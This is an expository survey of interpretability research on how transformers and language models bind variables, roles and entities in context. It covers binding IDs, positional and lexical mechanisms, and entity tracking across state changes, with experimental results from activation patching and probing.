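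The training data affected how quickly networks learned to do more than copy. Sequences that mix several groups repeat fewer facts, so copying solves fewer of them. Networks trained on more mixed sequences had a higher training loss but tended to generalise sooner and to do better on questions that copying can't answer. Judging these networks by training loss alone would have favoured the ones that copied more.

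### Following variables through a program

Variables in code also get their meaning from the prompt. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on programs with 16 assignments and a final question about one variable. A program might contain "k=2", "j=k" and "w=j" and end with a question about w. The network has to follow three links, or hops, to reach 2 while ignoring other chains, some of which branch off from the right one. After training on 450,000 programs with one to four hops, it answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

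The network improved in three phases. It first learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. It then started to answer with the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second, which raised its accuracy to 56%. This worked because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. In the third phase, it learned to follow the chain.

To trace how it did so, the researchers changed the digit at the start of a chain, for example from 2 to 7. They then patched activations from the changed program into the original one, one position and layer at a time. If the answer changed to 7, that activation carried the value. When the answer wasn't near the top of the program, the value moved along the chain in hops, from the 2 in "k=2" to the k in "j=k" and then to the j in "w=j". This happened mostly in layers 6 to 9, and heads in layer 11 moved the value to the output.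 One head in layer 8 helped with both the second and third hops, which suggests that the network represents the value in a similar way at each step.

The network also represented variable names and values separately. The researchers found 10 directions in the activations that predicted the digit and 26 that predicted the variable's name. Swapping only the digit directions between programs gave the expected answer 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time.

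The network didn't seem to keep a full table of variables and values. The researchers trained linear classifiers to read every variable's value from the activations at the end of each line. The best recovered 31% of the assigned values and the complete table only 9% of the time. A linear classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but this fits the patching results, which suggest that the network passes along the information needed to answer the question.

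The network kept its early shortcut: when the answer was on the first line, it still sent that digit almost directly to the output, and it used the method for following chains only when the shortcut would have failed. The two methods differed in how well they worked on programs of unfamiliar length. Although the network had trained only on programs with 16 assignments, it handled programs of 2 to 25 lines well if the answer was on the second line or later. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. Near-perfect test accuracy had given no sign that the network used two methods, one of which was fragile.

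The network also stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 hops when the answer wasn't on the first two lines. This is hard to reconcile with a value moving one hop per layer, because the network has only 12 layers. Patching also could trace the value only partway along four-hop chains. The mechanism must therefore include something that the researchers haven't described.

As in the algebra task, the choice of training data mattered a great deal. In early experiments, the programs had shorter chains and fewer distractors, and the network could succeed without tracking variables. It learned to track them only after Wu, Geiger and Millière deliberately extended long chains and balanced the number of hops. Researchers who study binding on simpler data may therefore explain a shortcut instead of binding.

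### Roles in large language models

Networks trained only on algebra or tiny programs could have learned methods that never appear in language models. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for mechanisms that operate on roles in 13 open models from four families. Their main task gives a model two examples of a pattern made from arbitrary tokens and asks it to complete a third. If the examples are "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", which follow the ABA pattern, the model should complete "ks ixe" with "ks". Under the ABB pattern, the answer would be "ixe". Llama-3.1 70B was right 95% of the time.

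They propose that the models do this in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example and mark the last one with its role, A or B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the roles in the examples to predict which role comes next.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that has this role in the unfinished example and copy it to the output.

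To separate roles from tokens, the researchers used pairs of prompts with different patterns but the same answer. An ABA prompt ending in "ks ixe" and an ABB prompt ending in "ixe ks" both call for "ks". A head that carries the token "ks" should have the same output in both prompts, so swapping that output between them should change nothing. If the head carries the role instead, putting its output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should make the model treat the pattern as ABB and answer "ixe". This is the same kind of evidence as in the algebra experiment with mixed sets, since "ixe" isn't the right answer to either prompt. For the retrieval heads, they used two prompts with the same pattern and switched the final two tokens, so that only the token to be copied differed.

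The swaps identified a fairly small number of heads for each stage, and the stages appeared across the layers in the expected order. Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any one stage quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas getting the same effect from the other heads required disabling almost all of them.

The symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads. Across the heads of the 70B model, symbolic induction scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with ordinary induction scores, but 0.86 with scores for function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. This fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot prompts in large models.

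All the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models had significant heads for all three stages. The evidence for GPT-2 models was weak, as one might expect from their poor performance on the task. The same three stages also appeared in puzzles about sequences of letters and in verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. But heads that scored high on the pattern task often didn't on the verbal analogies, and some of the correlations between the two sets of scores were negative. The models may use the same general procedure for these tasks, but to a considerable extent they carry it out with different heads.

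The roles aren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still contained some information about the particular tokens. But a classifier trained on those outputs to tell ABA from ABB with one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on an entirely different set. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers concluded that the model probably implements an approximate version of the three stages.

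Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, followed the same heads in three smaller models as the number of examples grew. With one example, Gemma 2-2B completed only 17% of ABA patterns correctly, but the circuit's three stages were already detectable. Patching in activations from a ten-example prompt raised its accuracy to 88%. With no examples, when the prompt was just two tokens, patching the induction and retrieval heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. The model completed the same two tokens with A or B depending on which pattern the patched activations came from. The circuit therefore exists before the model sees any examples, and examples seem to strengthen the signal it works on.

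Wessel also tested how much the roles depend on the tokens by patching symbolic induction heads from prompts that shared no tokens with the target. In Llama 3.1-8B, this worked as well as patching from matching prompts. In Gemma it had about 69% of the effect on ABA patterns, and in Qwen 3-4B about 52%. This suggests that the roles these heads carry are nearly independent of the tokens in Llama, but considerably less so in the other two models. The method also finds only parts that behave differently under the two patterns, so it can miss earlier processing that both patterns need.

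### What changes for the analyst

In the algebra task, the letter embeddings mainly need to differ from one another, so studying them alone would reveal almost nothing about copying or cancellation. The evidence for these comes from how activations change when the facts in the prompt change.

The analyst also can't check every input, as is possible in modular addition. There are about 29 billion ways to label the elements of a single ten-element group with distinct letters from a set of 16, before counting the choices of which facts to show. The analyst therefore has to estimate coverage from samples, which can miss rare failures.

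Findings about arithmetic with fixed symbols don't automatically apply to tasks in which symbols get their meaning from the prompt. A cyclic group with seven elements is the same thing as addition modulo 7, and a network that always sees the same numerals can solve it with circles. Networks that see it in random letters learned to copy and eliminate instead. The two kinds of network also differ in size and in the number of groups they trained on, among other things, so a cleaner comparison would train the same network with and without reshuffled letters. Cancellation in the networks trained on random letters is also no evidence that Llama uses cancellation to add 36 and 59, since those numerals have fixed meanings. Some tasks fall in between, such as the one in *Assign and Add*, where the prompt assigns ordinary numbers to variables.

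The statement "this head raises the logit of f" may be true of one algebra prompt and false of the next, so a description that holds across prompts has to refer to roles, as in "this head raises the logit of the answer to the matching fact". Experiments also have to separate roles from tokens. Averaging activations over every prompt that contains p mixes cases in which p is the identity with cases in which it isn't. If two prompts differ in both the role and the token, a successful patch won't show which of them the activation carried. The pairs that Yang and colleagues built avoid this problem, but building them required a guess about the roles before the experiment.

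### When ignoring content helps

A mechanism that works on roles doesn't depend on what the symbols are, so it may work on inputs very different from the training data, and the explanation of it may hold there too. This advantage can outweigh the difficulties above.

Todd and colleagues tested the algebra network on quasigroups, which obey the cancellation rule but don't have to be associative or have an identity. Its accuracy never exceeded 50% on questions where copying was impossible, but it reached 100% with about 50 facts on the questions that cancellation alone can settle. It failed almost completely on magmas, whose results needn't follow any rule, so one fact may reveal nothing about another. Someone could have predicted this pattern from the network's mechanisms, but not just from knowing that it had learned about groups.

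Ignoring content also leads to mistakes. The copying head responds to the form of a fact regardless of whether it is true, so it repeats false facts and applies reversed facts in groups where order matters. A correct description of the head's role predicts these mistakes too.

An ordinary transformer also isn't guaranteed to treat all symbols alike. In the algebra task, the researchers never used the letter *a* as the identity during training. When they trained classifiers to read which letters the network had ruled out, the one for *a* was the least accurate, at 77%, compared with 81% to 87% for the others. They suggest that the missing training cases may be the reason. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) reports that networks with fixed vocabularies more generally tend to rely on particular symbols and struggle when variables are renamed. It proposes a transformer that processes each interchangeable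 symbol in its own parallel stream, with shared weights, so that renaming provably can't affect the result.

Symbols that never appeared in training are harder still. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained small transformers on logic problems of the form "If A then B" and tested them with new variable names. They found that the output weights for unused tokens become almost identical during training. For plain gradient descent with weight decay, they proved that each step multiplies the distance between two unused tokens' weights by at most

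1 − ηλ + ηr²p

where η is the size of the training step, λ the strength of weight decay, r the largest possible length of the network's final vector, and p the highest probability that the network gives to either unused token. As the network learns that these tokens never occur, p approaches zero. Once r²p is smaller than λ, the factor is below 1 and the distance keeps shrinking.

The network then has trouble distinguishing two new names, even if it has learned the right rule for combining them. Lazić and colleagues got reliable results on new names by adding a direct way to copy input tokens to the output, training on more varied symbols, and either freezing the embeddings or resetting them periodically. They found the same collapse among 99 reserved tokens in Google's Gemma 3 models. This problem did not arise in the algebra network, because all 16 letters appeared throughout its training.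 Its success on unfamiliar groups therefore shows that its mechanisms can handle new relations among familiar symbols, but does not show how well they would handle new symbols.

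## Testing accounts of binding with more entities and changing states

Language models also have to link ordinary words for the length of one prompt, and since 2023 researchers have used increasingly hard prompts to test explanations of how they do it. The first explanation came mainly from prompts about two people. Later experiments used lists of twenty, and then prompts in which the facts change partway through. Parts of the first explanation have held up, but it leaves out much of what models do on longer and more complicated prompts.

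### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-30B prompts with two facts, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city one of them lives in. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, the model has to link Bob to Thailand and know Thailand's capital.

They proposed that the model does this with binding IDs. As it processes the text, the model attaches one ID to both "Alice" and "France" and another to "Bob" and "Thailand". When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's ID. The IDs only keep the pairs apart and carry no information about the names or countries, so the model can use the same two IDs for any other names and countries.

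This account makes two predictions. The first, factorizability, is that the country and its ID are the only information in the activations at a country's name that affects the answer. Suppose a second prompt begins with Carol and Japan. If a researcher overwrites the activations at "France" with those at "Japan", the model should place Alice in Tokyo and leave Bob in Bangkok, because "Japan" has the same ID that "France" had. Such replacements worked as predicted. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at both the name and the country, the model answered correctly about the new name and had no clear answer about the old one.

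The second prediction, position independence, is that the model finds the country by its ID and not by its place in the text. LLaMA models add position information separately at every layer, so a researcher can make an activation appear to come from another position in the text. Shifting the apparent positions of the two names until they had swapped places barely affected the answers. Shifting the countries made the later one slightly more likely, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treated this as a bias and corrected for it when they measured accuracy.

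They then tried to change the IDs directly. They assumed that the model simply adds an ID to a word:

activation at the k-th country = vector for the country + vector for ID k

If this is right, averaging over many prompts and subtracting the first country's activation from the second's cancels the countries and leaves the difference between the two IDs. Adding this difference to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" swaps their IDs without changing the countries, so the model should now place Alice in Bangkok. The same method works for names. The table gives the model's accuracy as judged by the original prompt, so a successful swap brings it close to zero:

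| IDs swapped | Accuracy on the first person | Accuracy on the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Countries and names | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing because the two swaps cancelled each other. If they had merely damaged the model, doing both would have made things worse. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher.

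The IDs also worked across tasks. In prompts about three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the IDs with differences taken from another task. IDs from a task about favourite foods gave 80% accuracy and those from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 88% for IDs from the original task and about 30% with none. Swapping IDs worked better in larger Pythia and LLaMA models than in smaller ones.

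One exception was a multiple-choice task that listed options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before giving a film review to classify. The researchers ran a second prompt with the letters swapped, and copied into the first prompt only its activations for the end of "Negative" and the space after it. This almost completely changed which letter the model gave. Under the binding-ID account it should have made no difference, since the word and its ID were the same in both prompts. The model had apparently stored the letter together with the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

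Another experiment suggested that longer lists might cause problems. Mixtures of binding IDs also worked as IDs, but only if they were far enough apart. When two IDs were too similar, the model matched people to countries little better than chance.

### Twenty pairs instead of two

Other researchers had concluded that the ID is in effect an order number. On this view, a model asked what Tim loves locates Tim in the fourth clause, then retrieves the food from that clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the positional mechanism. It can be compatible with position independence, because the model may assign the order number when it reads the clause, and the number may stay attached even if a researcher later makes the activation appear to come from elsewhere.

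Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspected that order numbers would become unreliable in long lists, and proposed two further mechanisms. One, the lexical mechanism, uses the word "Tim" in the question to find the clause that contains that name and retrieve the food paired with it.

The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. Models need something like this because information in them only moves forward through the text. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", which comes later, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name labelled with "tea". But the activations at "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves that pointer and follows it to "Tim".

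On an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, the researchers patched activations between prompts such as these:

| | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Second prompt | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

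They ran the second prompt, saved the activations at its last token and put them into the original prompt. They chose a layer at which the model has worked out where to look but hasn't yet fetched the answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different word:

- **Positional:** the question was about the second clause, and the second clause of the original prompt gives "jam".
- **Lexical:** the question was about Ann, who loves "ale" in the original prompt.
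- **Reflexive:** the pointer leads to "pie", which also appears in the original prompt.

If the patch has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

Since "pie" is also the right answer to the second prompt, the patch might have carried the answer itself. The researchers checked this by replacing "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", a word that the original prompt doesn't contain. The model did not answer "cod" after the same patch, but it did when they patched one layer later. The activations at the earlier layer therefore seem to have carried a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original prompt.

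With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism accounted for nearly all of Gemma 2-2B's answers when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but only about 20% when it pointed to the middle. The other answers in the middle came from the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, or from clauses near the one that the positional mechanism pointed to. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first in its clause, and the lexical mechanism when the answer came last. The researchers found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and in two of those models on ten tasks. It may help explain why Rai and colleagues' circuit for the first object in a list did badly on the eighth.

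They then combined the mechanisms into a formula. If P, L and R are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, the score for the answer in clause i is

score(i) = w_pos × bell curve centred on P + w_lex (if i = L) + w_ref (if i = R)

The lexical and reflexive terms each raise one clause's score. The positional term also raises the scores of nearby clauses, and its fitted curve is wider in the middle of the list than at the end. Suppose P is 10 and both L and R are 12. The positional term alone would favour clause 10 but leave a good deal of probability on 9, 11 and 12, so the other two terms could raise clause 12's score above clause 10's.

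Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to the probabilities that Gemma gave after patches with every combination of P, L and R, and tested it on combinations they had held back. On a task about musicians and instruments, its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the real probabilities, where 1 means identical. The paper's abstract reports this as "95% agreement", but it is not the share of answers predicted correctly, since giving every clause the same probability already scored 0.50. A positional mechanism that always picked exactly clause P scored only 0.44. The researchers found the three mechanisms in more models and tasks than they published formula scores for. Those scores cover two models on two tasks each and range from 0.92 to 0.96.

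The researchers inserted filler such as "this is a known fact" between the clauses to see whether the pattern would survive in longer text. In Gemma, the balance between the mechanisms changed little even when the filler made the prompt ten times longer. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the model relied somewhat more on a positional mechanism that had also become less precise. At 10,000 tokens, the model had almost no usable order information for the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. The researchers suggest this could be one reason language models tend to overlook facts in the middle of long documents.

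Varying the wording of each clause made no noticeable difference. Padding short lists with filler until they were as long as the 20-clause prompts didn't change much either, so the number of pairs seems to matter more than the number of words. However, the researchers deliberately wrote filler with nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact". The other people and objects in a real document might interfere far more.

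### Finding where an explanation applies

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the weak middle of the list by looking at each position in turn, which works only if someone already suspects that position matters. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such boundaries without knowing in advance what causes them.

The method starts with prompts that the model answers correctly and an explanation to test, here the purely positional one. Each pair of prompts counts as interchangeable if patching the relevant activation in each direction gives the answer that the explanation predicts. The next step is to search for a large group of prompts in which nearly every pair is interchangeable, and to look at what those prompts have in common.

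When Gemma 2-2B was given lists of ten clauses, only 24% of all pairs were interchangeable. But the search found a group in which the positional account worked well, made up mostly of questions about the first three clauses or the last one. A simple rule that sorted new prompts by clause number produced a group in which 81% of pairs were interchangeable. A classifier that used features of the model's activations raised this to 97%. Clause number therefore predicts well where the positional account holds, but the activations contain further information about this that nobody has yet described.

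The method shows which prompts to study next, but the researcher still has to work out why the explanation fails on them and identify any missing mechanism.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for two of the mechanisms inside individual attention heads. The match between a head's query and a key is a sum, so a researcher can split the query into parts and calculate how much each part contributes:

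attention score = part from clause order + part from word identity + everything else

They found the part that depends on order by comparing how queries match the keys of boxes in the right place in the list with how those queries match the keys of boxes in other places. They found the part that depends on word identity in a similar way, by changing the object in the question. In Llama 3.1-8B, with nine objects in nine boxes, order usually took up two or three dimensions of the space in which queries are matched with keys, and word identity took up nine or ten.

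Lee and colleagues exchanged these parts between the key of the correct box and the key of another box. Exchanging either part moved some of the head's attention to the other box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging random directions had almost no effect. This supports the claim that order and word identity act in parallel, even within a single head. If the order numbers of a long list have to share two or three dimensions, neighbouring clauses may end up with similar numbers. That would fit both the wide bell curve and Feng and Steinhardt's finding about IDs that are too close together, but Lee and colleagues didn't test the link.

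The "everything else" term isn't zero, so some of the attention score has no explanation yet. The method finds only features that a researcher already knows to look for.

### Boxes whose contents change

In all of these prompts, each fact stays true to the end. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied prompts in which some facts stop being true. Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, then gives instructions to add, remove or move objects, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

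A person might do this by keeping a list of what is in each box and updating it after every instruction. To see whether models keep such a list, Tang and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the activations at the last word of the prompt. One set of probes predicted which box each object was in. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes were right less than 30% of the time for the objects mentioned in the prompt, where chance is about 12%. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box in the question, and was right nearly 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. The results for Llama-3.1 70B were similar. The models represented the contents of one box well but the whole set of boxes poorly, though, as in Wu, Geiger and Millière's study of small programs, a full list might exist in a form that linear classifiers can't detect.

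A model could still work through the instructions for that one box in order, using earlier layers for earlier instructions. The layer where the box's previous contents are easiest to read should then come before the layer where its final contents are easiest to read, but it didn't. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant facts from the whole prompt in parallel, and only after the prompt shows which box matters. Small models that other researchers had fine-tuned to track a series of permutations did combine the changes layer by layer.

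CodeLlama processes adding an object to a box much like it processes an initial description of the box's contents. The heads that link an object to its box were mostly different for "the peach is in Box 1" and "Put the watch into Box 1". Yet patching these heads between the two circuits preserved the answers better than patching any other group of heads, so they seem to serve the same function. Both circuits also passed on order information through much the same directions in the activations.

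Removing an object was harder to study, because researchers have to explain why a word is missing from the answer. Tang and colleagues compared the object's logit with and without the sentence that removed it. The sentence raised the logits of the other objects in the prompt and hardly lowered that of the removed object, which therefore fell in the ranking. Surprisingly, the removed object also fell in the ranking when the question was about a different box from the one in the removal sentence.

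Probes found a "remove tag", a signal that an object had been removed, at two places in the removal sentence: the object's name and the box number. Tang and colleagues erased the tag from each place to see which one the model uses. Erasing it at the object's name made the model list the object again, while erasing it at the box number had no effect. So the tag that the model uses seems to mark the object as removed without recording which box it came from.

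This shortcut never causes a mistake in the original dataset because each object appears in only one box. Once somebody removes the jar, no box should contain it.

### Three mistakes predicted in advance

If the tag really ignores boxes, a model should make mistakes whenever the box matters. Tang and colleagues thought of three situations of this kind, none of which appeared in the existing dataset, and wrote 300 prompts for each:

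1. **Removing an object from the wrong box.** The hat is in Box 3, and the prompt gives the instruction to remove it from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
2. **Two objects with the same name.** There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. After the instruction to remove the pill from Box 0, Box 3 should still contain one.
3. **Putting an object back.** The prompt removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0, so Box 0 should contain it.

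In each case, the model is predicted to leave the object out. When it did, the researchers erased the tag at one layer and checked whether the model then included the object. The repair rates are for the layer where erasing the tag restored the object most often.

| Situation | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1 70B | Failures repaired, 13B | Failures repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
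| Wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same name | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

Here, an account of one signal predicted three kinds of failure that the standard test couldn't have shown, and erasing that signal reversed many of those failures. Few analyses of narrow tasks have predicted unseen behaviour this well. Wang and colleagues had also predicted mistakes from their circuit, but they didn't trace the errors back to it.

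Some of the failures may have other causes. CodeLlama-13B isn't good at this task even on ordinary prompts. Without examples, it gave the exact contents of a non-empty box only 13% of the time after a single change to that box. This makes the repairs important evidence, because erasing the tag would be unlikely to bring the pill back if the model had simply lost track of it. The wrong-box prompts are also slightly unfair, because a reader might assume that the box number is a mistake and that the hat should be removed anyway. The prompts with two pills are a cleaner test, and the failure rates there are lower but still substantial.

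The account doesn't fully explain the third situation, in which an object is put back. The model has to identify which instruction came last, and erasing the tag doesn't supply that information, which is probably why it repaired only 24% of the smaller model's failures. The larger model almost never failed, so it must have some way of using the later instruction that the permanent-tag account doesn't describe. Its 50% repair rate is uninformative because it had only a handful of failures to repair.

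An explanation based only on CodeLlama-13B would have been partly right about Llama-3.1 70B in two situations and almost completely wrong in the third. Tang and colleagues saw signs of a removal mechanism that does depend on the box, but it was too weak to override the tag. They also couldn't find the heads that read the tag. CodeLlama dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, so the experiments don't show whether newer models make the same mistakes.

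The removal signal at the box number, which would have been the better one to use, became harder to read as prompts included more instructions, while the signal at the object's name stayed fairly steady. This may explain why models do better on such problems when they write out their reasoning. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning breaks a long chain of instructions into stretches short enough for a model to track.

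### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompts then give an instruction to swap the contents of Boxes R and S, followed by a question about what is in Box R. The instruction names no objects, so a tag on an object can't help with it.

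The model might change its record of both boxes as soon as it reads about the swap, or it might keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when it answers a question. Box R starts with binding ID 0 and Box S with binding ID 1. In the second case, when asked about Box R, the model would change 0 to 1, look for the object with ID 1 and find the sock.

Oh and Demberg found evidence for the second method, which they call rebinding, in four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They patched activations position by position to see where the information came from. In Gemma 2-9B, the information about the sock came directly from its first mention in the prompt. The information about the boxes mattered mainly after the swap, and patching had a stronger effect at the end of the prompt than at the end of the swap sentence. If the model had already updated its record, the information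 about the sock should have reached the answer through Box R.

They then found that 38 of the same model's 672 attention heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time. The full model chose correctly 100% of the time, and random sets of 38 heads did so 34% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three objects.

Another experiment tested whether some of these heads carry a location or the object itself. The researchers wrote a prompt in which the answer was the first object in the list instead of the second, and copied only the heads' attention patterns into the original prompt. For one group of heads, this raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original list, by 6.79. In a control that changed the object but kept its place in the list, copying the attention patterns raised the new object's logit by only 0.26. This group of heads therefore carries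 the object's location.

This agrees with Tang and colleagues' account that models do much of the computation when they reach the question. They had suggested that their models might not update step by step because the instructions name each object. Oh and Demberg's swap instructions mention only the boxes, and the models still seemed to delay updating, so naming the objects can't be the whole reason.

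But the two accounts don't yet form one theory. A removal can be almost independent of the box, while a swap depends entirely on boxes, and neither study combined removals with swaps. Even for swaps, the models stored binding information differently. The Gemma models had it in both the queries and the keys of the relevant heads, while the Llama models had it mainly in the keys.

### Do different models bind in the same way?

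Models differ greatly in how many pairs they can recall. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models longer and longer lists of people and tasks, and recorded the length at which accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy on one pair. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, this length ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the longest list they could test. The Pythia models reached only 3 to 6, even at 12 billion parameters. These figures measure the limits of the models' behaviour when the facts don't change, but they don't identify which mechanism reaches its limit.

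Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared the parts that three models use for the simplest version of the task, with two people and two cities. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers of about the same size. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Xu chose heads by what they attend to, such as the right city or the previous token, and disabled each set in turn by fixing the heads' outputs at their averages. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

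| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to the right city | +37 | −27 | −9 |
| Heads that attend to the previous token | −6 | −32 | −38 |
| Induction heads | −14 | −18 | about −6 |
| Random heads in the same layers as the first set | −8 | +6 | about −6 |

Before any of this, accuracy was 49% for Pythia, 79% for OLMo and 91% for OLMoE.

OLMo and OLMoE both depended most on heads that attend to the previous token. In Pythia, disabling the heads that looked as if they did the binding raised accuracy to 86%. Most of these heads attend mainly to the first token of the text and only secondarily to the cities, and Xu thinks their usual output was interfering with the computation that finds the answer. When Xu excluded such heads and disabled the next best candidates instead, Pythia's accuracy fell by 16 points, so those candidates did contribute.

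The same correction failed on OLMo. All five heads in the first set again attended mainly to the first token, but three of them helped with the task, and the heads that replaced them had no clear effect. Xu recommends disabling heads one at a time, because a rule that separates useful heads from harmful ones in one model can misclassify heads in another.

Pythia is a poor choice for this comparison because it could barely do the task. The three models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison doesn't show why their results differ. Different models might also use different heads to attach the same kind of ID to Alice and her city, much as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying. Feng and Steinhardt's swaps could test this, because a swap changes the IDs themselves and doesn't require knowing which heads produced them.
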